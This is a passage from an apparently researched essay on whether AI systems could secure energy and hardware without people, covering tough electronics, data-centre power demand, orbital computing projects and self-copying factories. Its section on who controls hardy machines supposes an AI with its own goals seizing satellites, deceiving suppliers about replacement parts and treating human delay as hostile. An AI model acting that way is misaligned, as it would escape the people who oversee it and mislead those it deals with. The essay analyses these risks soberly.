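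This is extraordinary toughness, but the memory chip had only 195 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. A modern AI chip has tens of billions. NASA compares the complexity of its silicon carbide electronics to that of commercial electronics in the 1970s, and a superintelligence could not run on anything like them. Engineers currently have to sacrifice computing power for toughness, as the shortcomings of radiation-hardened chips also show. This weakens the simplest version of the durability premise, in which one machine is both much tougher and much more intelligent than a person.

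Engineers can shelter a machine's delicate parts. NASA's Parker Solar Probe flies so close to the Sun that the light is more than 400 times as strong as it is at the Earth. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), the laboratory that runs the mission, says that the probe's carbon-foam shield can withstand about 1,430°C and keeps the instruments behind it at room temperature. NASA says that by March 2026 the probe had made six passes at its closest distance and was in excellent condition. It estimates from its models that the front of the shield was at about 930°C during these passes.

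The Parker Solar Probe can withstand the Sun's heat for years, while a Venus lander lasts for hours, because the heat comes from one direction and the back of the probe faces cold, empty space. But the probe survives by keeping out nearly all the energy around it. Near the Sun, it folds its solar panels almost completely into the shade and pumps water through them to cool them.

A machine doesn't need to go that close to the Sun to collect energy. Ordinary panels and chips can handle sunlight at the Earth's distance, and a bigger collector there can gather as much power as a small one near the Sun. The largest supply of energy is therefore available in places that are fairly mild for electronics but deadly to people.

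### Cold, vacuum and time

Cold seldom harms electronics. NASA ran its silicon carbide chips at −190°C, and many ordinary chips work better when cool. Batteries and lubricants tolerate cold less well, so a machine with moving parts may need a heater where a bare circuit would not.

Vacuum suffocates people but does little direct harm to a circuit board, and it prevents rust. Its main drawback for machines is the lack of air to carry heat away, so a computer in orbit needs radiators.

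Aging is a bigger problem for machines than the other hazards. The two Voyager probes, launched by NASA in 1977, were still sending data more than 45 years later, so simple electronics can last about as long as a human career. But the probes have had a lot of help from engineers on Earth, who rescued Voyager 1 in 2024 by moving software away from a broken memory chip. Google's planners assume their AI satellites will work for only five years, while a person can expect to live for about eighty and can have children.

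### Why hardy parts do not make a hardy system

NASA's Venus chips had done so well on their own that the team put ten newer ones on a circuit board as a prototype of a lander's electronics. Neudeck, Chen and colleagues report in *Venus Surface Environmental Chamber Test of SiC JFET-R Multi-Chip Circuit Board* that the board stopped working at 107°C, while the chamber was heating up to 460°C. Only one of the ten chips seems to have failed. Its insulating layers had cracked around microscopic bumps, which the team suspects grew from material left behind during manufacture. They think most of the cracking happened before the test, while they were attaching the chips to their packages at 600°C. A simpler chip that they tested separately in the same chamber worked for all eleven days of the test.

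According to Physics Today, two chips in an earlier experiment survived nearly 22 days of simulated Venus conditions, but a cable connecting one of them to the instruments outside short-circuited.

This keeps happening because a machine becomes less likely to survive as the number of parts it needs grows. If a system needs all n of its parts, and each independently has a probability p of surviving, the whole system survives with probability pⁿ. A board that needs all ten of its chips, each 95% likely to survive, has only a 60% chance of surviving. For a machine with a thousand essential parts, each 99.9% reliable, the chance is 37%, and an AI data centre has millions of parts.

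Designers deal with this by adding spares, so that no single failure is fatal until the spares run out. On the ground, technicians replace Google's failed AI chips by hand, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call "obviously impracticable in space". They say the simplest solution is to launch more chips than the job requires.

Living things have a better solution, which is to repair themselves. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can survive a dose of about 5,000 grays, more than thirty times the highest dose Google gave its chip. The radiation breaks its DNA into hundreds of pieces, as it would another organism's, but the bacterium puts them back together within hours. People are much worse at this, but they also heal cuts, fight off infections and repair much of the everyday damage to their DNA.

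Living things also make their own replacements from whatever is around them. A potato plant needs soil, water, air and light to produce more potatoes. To produce another AI chip, people need mines, purified chemicals, a reliable electricity grid and a factory that costs billions of dollars. The most advanced chips also require machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chip factories have always depended on farming, which people did for ten thousand years before the first chip factory was built.

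People in orbit, however, have no such independence. Astronauts live on supplies from Earth and would die within months if these stopped. With present technology, neither people nor machines could keep themselves going in space for long, although a machine can go much longer without a delivery.

### What would a self-sustaining AI need?

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to estimate how far machines are from independence. With help from ChatGPT, Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that an AI would need to survive physically without people. They include ways to repair itself, make spare parts, acquire raw materials, secure energy and copy its own hardware. Some concern software or cooperation, such as learning from new experience and devising ethical rules for a society of AIs.

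He then asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 means a few months to several years of work, level 4 means several decades to a century, and level 5 means possibly over a century. The models rated each technology in four situations: with people on hand to help, with people helping from a distance, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space.

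Yamakawa did this five times, three with versions of ChatGPT and two with Google's Gemini. In four of the runs, every technology became harder as human help decreased, and space was the hardest setting. Copying hardware, acquiring resources and developing ethics came out as especially difficult. He concluded from these runs that an AI working alone with current technology would probably need more than a century to become fully independent. With people's full support, it might take several decades.

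In the remaining run, Gemini reversed the order, rating independence hardest with human help and easiest for AIs alone in space, where it might take only a few decades. Yamakawa suggests why this might be true: sunlight is abundant, conditions are steady, machines break down for fewer reasons than on Earth, and no regulator forbids risky experiments. These points are reasonable, but the same model gave opposite results on two occasions when asked essentially the same question, which is a strong reason to distrust its answers.

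The figure of a century is weak for other reasons too. Nobody calculated it from the steps involved in building a mine or a chip factory. "Over a century" is the top label on the scale, so any model that rated a task extremely hard would give that answer. The four runs that agree are not independent, because language models are trained on much of the same text. The rating for space also leaves out much of the problem, because it assumes that people have already overcome the basic difficulties of building a facility there.

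Yamakawa warns readers not to trust the forecasts much, though he adds that human predictions often lack clear logic too. In a companion preprint, Yamakawa (2024) gives a wider range, expecting superintelligence within a decade and self-sustaining digital life within several decades to a few hundred years after that. The list of technologies is more useful than either estimate because it shows how much an AI would have to do besides think. A superintelligence might get through the list far faster than people, but it would still have to wait for experiments to run and concrete to set.

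### Who controls the hardy machines?

People can use energy from places where they cannot live, as they do with North Sea gas. This answers the durability premise as long as people control the machines that do the work. TEPCO uses robots at Fukushima because nobody can get close to the melted fuel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Radiation Levels Not "Soaring" At Fukushima Daiichi*. At present people own the robots, so the robots' toughness extends people's reach.

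People can stay in control even when a machine acts alone for a time. According to NASA (2025), the Parker Solar Probe was out of contact with Earth and steering itself during its close approach in June 2025. But it was following its operators' plan, and it reported back to them afterwards.

People do have reason to hand over more of the decisions in hostile places. A radio signal takes between three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there in real time. Citing the newspaper Nikkei, Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that the Japanese government and TEPCO intend to try robots at Fukushima that an AI system controls by itself. The industry ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen for the effort. People would still choose the goal, but they would see and approve fewer of the steps.

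People lose control of an AI if it pursues goals of its own and they cannot stop it. Hardy machines would be harder to stop because they can operate where people cannot easily go. A technician can walk into a data centre and cut the power, but cannot do the same to a satellite or a factory on an asteroid. People would have to send other machines, which would be just as hardy as the AI's. The outcome would then depend on which side's machines were more capable and on whether the ones people sent remained under human control.

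AI's dependence on spare parts gives people another form of control, at least for now. An AI that seized a fleet of satellites like Google's would have no technicians and no way to make new chips, and its hardware would have a planned life of five years. If people stopped launching replacements, the AI would slowly lose its computers. Yamakawa describes people's physical abilities as a bargaining chip and suggests that people might delay AI's independence to keep that leverage. He also warns that an AI that intended to survive might treat the delay as a hostile act.

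Being able to withhold help also gives people less bargaining power than it seems, because an AI wouldn't need help from everyone. It could pay a few companies to launch its replacement parts, or deceive them about what the parts were for. People would have to agree among themselves to withhold their help, and they would lose their bargaining power once machines could run the mines and chip factories without them.

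## Where do AI systems get their energy today, on the ground and in orbit?

AI systems get nearly all their electricity from the grids that also supply homes and factories. They run mainly in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Data centres of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.3% of the power humanity uses in all forms. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

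Computing in orbit has barely begun. Google and the American start-up Starcloud have each flown one satellite carrying modern AI chips. Together, the two satellites' solar panels could have powered one small kettle.

### Demand on the ground

Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for all electricity use, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In data centres built for AI, it rose by 50%. The agency projects that data centres' share of the world's electricity will rise from 1.5% in 2025 to about 3% in 2030, when they will use 950 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the IEA says Japan uses now. Nachtrieb and Smith used 1.5% for AI alone in their waste-heat projections, so they probably overstated AI's starting point.

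This growth has continued even though the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, the queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But people now also ask AI systems for videos, long chains of reasoning and multi-step tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

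The industry is short of equipment and grid connections more than energy. Developers are waiting for gas turbines, memory chips and approval to connect to the grid. Some in the United States plan to generate their own electricity from gas, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site power by 2030. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it is expensive because a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its computers use.

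### Do data centres raise household bills?

The effect on bills depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new lines. Suppose a local network costs $100 million a year to run and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so the charge is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre then uses another 200 million. If the existing lines can carry the load, the same cost is spread over more units and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the network needs another $40 million a year for new lines and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. Households would still pay less than before if the data centre covered that $40 million itself on top of the normal charge.

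The IEA similarly argues that steady demand can lower prices where there is surplus supply, as reliably full planes let an airline sell cheaper tickets, but can raise them where supply is tight. Data centres pose a particular risk because they are large, cluster together and take less time to build than power stations. Developers also tend to ask for a bigger connection than they use at first. A utility may therefore build capacity before it is needed, and its other customers may have to help pay for that capacity.

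This analysis explains how bills could rise, but it doesn't measure how much households have actually paid because of data centres. That is hard to measure because the 2022 energy crisis and the more recent conflict in the Middle East have also affected prices. The evidence suggests only that data centres can push up bills in some places, and that regulators can reduce the risk by charging data centres for the grid they need.

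### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to audit every data-centre project waiting for a connection. They could approve no more projects until the audit was finished. ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner. That total is more than five times the grid's record demand, according to *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

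The data centre requests alone total nearly eight times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. Developers will not build that much in one state. A developer can apply for several sites and build on only one, so the grid operator is unsure how many power lines the state needs.

Besides whether the projects are real, the audit covers power demand, plans for generating electricity, water use, public incentives, effects on the community and ownership, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026). ERCOT had planned to notify developers on 7 August how it had classified their projects, but it suspended the notices, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). A 2025 Texas law already obliged customers using 75 megawatts or more to cut their use when the grid requires it, among other duties.

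Abbott said his priority was to protect Texans' "safety and quality of life" (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*, 2026). He was also running for re-election that autumn (Webb, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, 2026).

All the parties to this dispute were people or organisations run by people. Developers requested the electricity for the computers, and an elected official could hold up more than 1,800 projects with a letter. No AI system applied for a connection or tried to keep one, so the episode provides very little evidence about what an AI with its own goals would do.

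It does show that computers and households already compete for the same electricity. Computers can tolerate places that people can't, but their owners still put most of them near people, where there are power lines, roads and technicians.

### What has flown

Orbit is appealing because sunlight is plentiful and there are no neighbours to object to construction. In November 2025 SpaceX launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Starcloud says that in orbit it trained a language model on the complete works of Shakespeare and ran a version of Google's Gemini, according to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026).

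Starcloud's next satellite should generate about 8 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times as much as Starcloud-1, according to the Russian technology article *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026). That implies about 80 watts for Starcloud-1. Its H100 would draw several hundred watts at full load, so the chip presumably ran in short bursts on battery power.

Google launched its first test satellite for Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. It carries four of Google's own AI chips, which together have about the computing power of one server in a data centre, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Its solar panels supply about one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google's laboratory radiation tests had gone fairly well, but the chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool.

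These experiments show that ordinary AI chips can work in orbit for at least short periods, but not that a large computer could run there continuously or cheaply.

### What the companies have announced

Starcloud-2 will weigh 450 kilograms. In March its makers planned to launch it in October 2026, but by August they had moved the date to January 2027. The company also plans a three-tonne, 200-kilowatt satellite and has applied to fly up to 88,000 satellites. Google intends to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. It has also booked a flight on New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

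SpaceX has not yet flown a data-centre satellite, but its plans are by far the largest. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million of them. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy from its star. SpaceX projects that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would provide 100 gigawatts of computing, according to Introl (2026), a data-centre services company; the Sun's output is nearly four thousand trillion times as much.

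The FCC approved the plan, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on 25 November. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but the FCC set deadlines anyway. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). It loses its permission if it misses these deadlines. The company says it will start much sooner, though reports differ on whether the first launch will come in the third or fourth quarter of 2027.

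The approval is also limited by altitude, because the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for preventing debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. To fly higher, the company must first submit a final plan for those altitudes. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC in March, includes a sample layout that puts all 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres up. Unless the layout has changed, the approval does not yet allow SpaceX to launch any of them to their intended orbits.

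Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026) calculates that if SpaceX had one satellite in orbit at the 2033 deadline, it would need to add about 137 a day to reach 100,000 two years later. Starting now would cut that to about 30 a day, still nearly three times the worldwide daily average in 2025. According to Mathur's *Data centres in space?*, Amazon, which runs a rival satellite network, suggested that deploying the full million could take centuries. At the worldwide 2025 rate, it would take about 250 years.

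Satellites also wear out. SpaceX's new internet satellites should last about five years, and its Starship rocket can carry at most 60 of them per launch, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). If the same numbers held for Starmind, keeping a million satellites in service would take nine Starship launches a day. Starship carried 26 satellites on each of its flights of 28 September and 13 November 2026.

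### A one-megawatt computer in orbit

A one-megawatt (million-watt) computer uses about 1% as much power as a large AI data centre. In orbit, it would need solar panels to collect that energy and radiators to get rid of it as heat.

With sunlight at 1,360 watts per square metre and panels that turn 30% of it into electricity, the area needed is

1,000,000 / (1,360 × 0.30) ≈ 2,450 square metres

which is about nine tennis courts. Google says a panel in orbit can generate up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. That is about right for a place where sunlight averages 170 watts per square metre over the year, but in a sunny desert the advantage is closer to five times.

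The calculation also assumes constant sunlight, which a satellite gets if its orbit roughly follows the line between day and night. Half the satellites in SpaceX's sample layout would instead orbit at about 30 degrees to the equator and spend up to about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. To run continuously, they would need batteries and about 50% more solar panel area.

Nearly all of that megawatt ends up as heat, which the satellite can lose only by radiating it, because a vacuum is a very good insulator, as SatNews' *The “Physics Wall* (2026) explains. A flat radiator that gives off heat from both sides emits

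P = 2 × ε × σ × A × T⁴

where P is the power in watts, A is the area of one side and T is the temperature in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each side gives off 413 watts per square metre, so a megawatt needs about 1,200 square metres. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the radiator would also absorb heat from the Earth and perhaps the Sun.

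Raising the radiator's temperature by 50 degrees would cut the area nearly in half, to about 650 square metres. But heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so the chips would have to run hotter than the radiator.

Cooling a large computer in orbit is therefore physically possible, with radiators about half the size of the solar panels, but the engineering is harder than that area suggests. Pipes must carry heat from chips a few centimetres across to a surface the size of several tennis courts, fold up inside a rocket, and work for years without repairs. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, warns in *Data Centers in Space* (2026) that cooling could be a major engineering challenge. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, also questions whether companies can cool large data centres in space.

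The companies could avoid building one huge radiator by spreading the work over many small satellites. Five of Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellites would supply a megawatt, and each would need about 240 square metres of radiator. The satellites would then have to exchange data by laser fast enough to work as one computer.

### What launch price would make orbit competitive?

Launching the computer now costs between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram, according to The Free Press Journal. Google estimates that orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if the price falls to about $200 per kilogram. The table applies these prices to the companies' own figures for mass and power.

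| Design | Mass per megawatt | Launch cost at today's prices | Launch cost at $200 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-2, due in January 2027 | 56 tonnes | $84–163 million | $11 million |
| Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellite | 15 tonnes | $23–44 million | $3 million |
| SpaceX's projection | 10 tonnes | $15–29 million | $2 million |

On the ground, running a one-megawatt load continuously for five years takes 43.8 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $3.5 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a satellite weighs 15 tonnes per megawatt and lasts five years, launching it costs less than buying that electricity once launch prices fall below about $230 per kilogram, which is close to Google's figure. At Starcloud-2's mass per megawatt, launch prices would have to fall to about $60 per kilogram.

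This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites and the savings on land and buildings. It also ignores repairs, which matter a great deal because a megawatt's worth of AI chips costs tens of millions of dollars, several times as much as the electricity they use in five years. Cheap sunlight therefore saves only a small part of the total cost, and that saving could easily be less than the cost of chips that break where no technician can replace them.

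The developers disagree widely about when running AI in orbit will cost no more than running it on the ground. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expects this in mid-2028. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2026 that orbit would be the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. Google expects costs to match about seven years later than Johnston does. It has less incentive to be optimistic than a start-up looking for investors, or than SpaceX, which used the idea to promote its public share sale in June, as Tokos points out.

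Even if launch prices were low, a company would still need to book a rocket. SpaceX's partners say that shared places on its Falcon 9 rocket may run out around the end of 2028, as the company moves to Starship. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, calls booking launches the hard part of Starcloud's plan. Starcloud is designing its larger satellite for Starship, so SpaceX would be both its main supplier and its biggest competitor.

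The case for orbit is much better in energy terms. The astronomer Aaron Boley says that each tonne sent into orbit takes 10 to 30 tonnes of fuel, in KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026). A 15-tonne satellite might therefore need up to 450 tonnes. If all of that were methane, a one-megawatt satellite would take about nine months to collect as much energy as burning the fuel released. The actual time would be shorter, because rockets also carry a great deal of liquid oxygen. This estimate ignores the energy needed to make the satellite and the rocket. Boley's concern is the exhaust, much of which could end up in the upper atmosphere.

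### Do these projects support the argument?

The projects slightly support the physical side of the argument. They show that AI chips can run on sunlight in orbit, and the energy comparison suggests that a collector there could gather as much energy as its launch used. But these satellites gather energy for companies that sell computing to people, not for goals of their own. People build them, launch them and send them instructions.

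The reasons for going to orbit partly fit Moravec's forecast that pressures on Earth would push robot companies into space. Musk likes orbit partly because there are no neighbouring landowners to complain, and the pause in Texas shows how much trouble people on the ground can cause a developer. If people make energy on Earth expensive enough to use, the companies using it may look elsewhere even if nobody forces them to leave.

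However, the prospect of more energy in orbit has not yet led any company to leave the grid to households. Google runs large data centres on Earth while it tests satellites, and the IEA expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use by 2030. This is only weak evidence for the displacement argument over the separation argument, because these companies are competing for human customers, and an AI with different goals might choose differently. Orbit is also still too expensive to replace the grid, so the companies have not yet had to choose between them.

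Unlike the bankrupt company's factory in Moravec's scenario, these satellites could not carry on without people. If Google abandoned its satellite, the machine would have about a kilowatt of power, no way to make spare parts, and at most six years before it burned up in the atmosphere.

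## How fast could machines build an energy supply of their own?

If machines could make and repair everything they run on, their energy supply could grow from what humanity uses today to the Sun's whole output in decades or centuries. How long this would take depends mostly on the doubling time, which is how long their energy capacity takes to double. Estimates that assume full automation range from a week to about two years. Human energy use has doubled about every 29 years on average since the 1950s.

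### Factories that make factories

A factory that makes only solar panels adds roughly the same amount of power every year, but one that also builds copies of itself adds a growing amount, because the copies soon produce panels and more factories too.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. His machine follows a tape of instructions to assemble a second machine from spare parts, then copies the tape into it. It can copy the tape without needing instructions for what is on it, which answers critics' objection that a machine would have to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on forever. However, von Neumann's machine uses ready-made parts, while a real factory would have to make them out of rock.

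In the summer of 1980 a NASA team worked out how such a factory might operate on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a 100-tonne "seed" that lands, puts up a canopy of solar panels and mines the soil with robots. It would use about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setup, it would produce its own weight in equipment every year.

The team calculated that after 18 years this industry could produce about 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly as much as all human industry at the time. This estimate is optimistic in two ways. The 18 years are working years, and the team's table allows two calendar years for each, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The estimate also assumes that all the factories work together on each new one with no loss of efficiency, so a thousand factories would finish the next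 in under nine hours. If each factory builds only its own copy, output after 18 working years is 13 million tonnes a year, about 280 times less.

The team recommended that NASA have a factory like this running early in the twenty-first century. Nobody has built one, on the Moon or on Earth.

### Closure

Closure is the share of an industrial system's parts, materials and repairs that the system can supply itself. The NASA team reviewed studies estimating that factories in space could reach 90% to 96% closure. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts". These included computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

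A small gap in closure can stop exponential growth. Suppose each 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes of parts from Earth. The first copy is easy to supply, but after twenty doublings there are about a million factories, and the next doubling takes 5 million tonnes of parts, five times what SpaceX hopes to launch in a year. If Earth can send only 5,000 tonnes a year, the industry can add only 1,000 factories a year, so its growth becomes linear however fast its robots work.

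Closing the gap is hard because each missing part needs a machine to make it, and that machine may need other missing parts. The list of machines eventually ends if supplying one missing part adds, on average, less than one new missing part, and otherwise it goes on forever. Human industry as a whole shows that the list can end, at least with people doing some of the work, but Freitas and Gilbreath say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

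Closure can also make copying very slow. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, a lunar factory that extracted all 84 elements common in industry would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to sift huge amounts of soil for the rare ones. The team identified 18 elements that it thought would be enough, even for the factory's computers. Extracting only these could make copying up to a thousand times faster. But the team was thinking of the chips of 1980, and today's best chips also contain copper, tungsten and hafnium, which are not on the list.

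An industry could start with low closure and raise it over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* models a lunar industry that people operate from Earth at first but that later runs by itself. The industry needs only 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth over about 20 years. By then it has between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of its own, a range so wide that the model is not much use as a forecast. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), the seed weighs 10 tonnes and grows to 100 tonnes before it starts copying itself. Some modern designs still rely on deliveries from Earth. Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines for the Moon, would import salt for chemical processing.

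### How doublings add up

The formula for steady exponential growth is

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T)

where P₀ is the power at the start, P(t) is the power after t years and T is the doubling time. After three doubling times, power is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times what it was.

The Sun's output is about twenty trillion times humanity's present energy use. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it, since 44 doublings multiply a number by nearly eighteen trillion. The table shows how long 44 doublings would take, and how long the deuterium in the oceans would last if energy use grew at the same pace and deuterium were the only source.

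| Doubling time | From present human use to the Sun's whole output | Until the oceans' deuterium runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| 1 year | 44 years | 34 years |
| 10 years | 440 years | 310 years |
| 29 years, the recent human average | 1,300 years | 850 years |

The oceans hold enough deuterium to supply today's energy use for 26 billion years, but it would run out in 34 years if energy use doubled every year. An equal supply from a second Earth would add only one more year. The waste-heat limit means that nobody could use the fuel this fast on a habitable Earth, but a large reserve is still poor protection against shortage if energy use keeps growing. The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars, so an industry that already used all of the Sun's output would need at most about 40 more doublings to use the output of every star.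 Those doublings could not happen every year, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

The total time is proportional to the doubling time and depends much less on the seed's starting power. NASA's 1.7-megawatt seed would need 23 doublings to match current human energy use. A seed a thousand times as powerful would need only ten fewer doublings.

Most of the growth also comes very late. An industry that doubles every year would still have less than a thousandth of the Sun's output ten years before it had all of it.

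### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known estimate of how long it would take to build a Dyson swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how easily a civilisation could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg found that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch fusion-powered probes, weighing 15 tonnes each, to every galaxy they could reach. The civilisation would first have to capture that output, so they also estimated how long it would take to turn the planet Mercury into solar collectors.

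The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power on Mercury.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
3. A tenth of the power goes on throwing material into space, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost.
4. The material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit.
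5. Half of the planet is suitable for making collectors.

New collectors supply the power to mine more of Mercury, and the mined material is used to build more collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years.

A rough version of the calculation shows why this is so quick. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors delivers about 3 billion watts after losses. A tenth of that power can lift about 33 kilograms off the planet every second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material, at the paper's average of 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If these are all finished by the end of the five years, the collecting area grows 670-fold with each five-year step, and six steps are enough to surround the Sun.

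In the same rough calculation, starting with a thousandth of the panels adds about five years, and lifting a tenth as much material with the same power adds about 16 years. The five-year delay matters more than either, since doubling it adds about 24 years. By the paper's figures, a collector would supply as much energy as was used to produce it in under three days, but its successors would take years to come into service.

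But the calculation depends most on an assumption missing from the list, that the refineries, launchers and robots multiply 670-fold every five years along with the collectors. It counts energy and time but not this equipment. Multiplying that fast requires almost complete closure, and by the end the machines would be lifting more than ten billion times as much material each year as people now mine in iron ore. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the assumption with the general premise that any task that can be performed can also be automated. They add that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop is possible.

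That seems right, but the 31-year figure depends on machines being able to copy their whole industry. If they can, taking a planet apart could take decades rather than millennia. The paper offers much less evidence that they can. In a later talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong guessed that the whole world working together could put the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury in about 15 years. The rest of the industry would be harder to build than the panels.

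### Estimates for an automated economy

Other researchers start with today's economy and ask how fast it could grow if machines did all the work. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, discusses this in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work the most productive people can.) He argues that growth would then depend on how fast machines could copy themselves, not on the number of people. Some complex organisms copy themselves in days, so the interview gives every few months as a possibly conservative estimate of how often a machine economy could do the same.

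Shulman calculates that using 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give each person about a million watts, which is about nine doublings of current energy use per person. At three months per doubling, that would take a little over two years. After that, he expects waste heat to push industry into space, where he estimates there is about 2 billion times as much energy and capacity to shed heat as on Earth.

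Organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are a limited guide to how fast machines could copy themselves. Bacteria are made mostly of a few common elements and grow on food already dissolved around them. They don't have to smelt steel or build rockets. Machines might one day work in a similar way, but today's factories do not.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, has explored even faster growth. In its *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. They describe an "industrial explosion" in three stages: AI systems first direct human workers, then robots copy themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Weekly doubling would presumably happen in the last stage, which relies on technology that nobody has.

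The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. To calculate this, Binder divides the American economy into 398 sectors in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, using official figures for what each sector buys from the others, how much equipment it has and how quickly that equipment wears out. Binder then works out the fastest possible growth if robots replace all the workers and all output goes into expansion.

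In Binder's main case, $100 of equipment produces about $59 of additional equipment a year. With continuous reinvestment, the stock of equipment doubles in 1.2 years, or in nine months if every factory runs nonstop. If people consume some of the output, these times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively. The robots hardly slow this growth, because Binder assumes that one costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

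This is much better evidence than a comparison with bacteria, because the data come from existing steel mills and machine shops. However, Binder assumes full automation without showing that it will happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The resource estimates also stop at an economy ten times today's size, which is a little over three doublings, while reaching the Sun's output takes 44.

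### What intelligence could speed up

Greater intelligence could shorten the doubling time a great deal. On paper, the NASA team made its factory's copying time up to a thousand times shorter just by designing out rare elements. Better planning can also shorten construction. Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. An economy designed to double every year would also have little reason to make things that last forty years, because half of its equipment would always be less than a year old. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, makes a similar point about cheap, disposable infrastructure.

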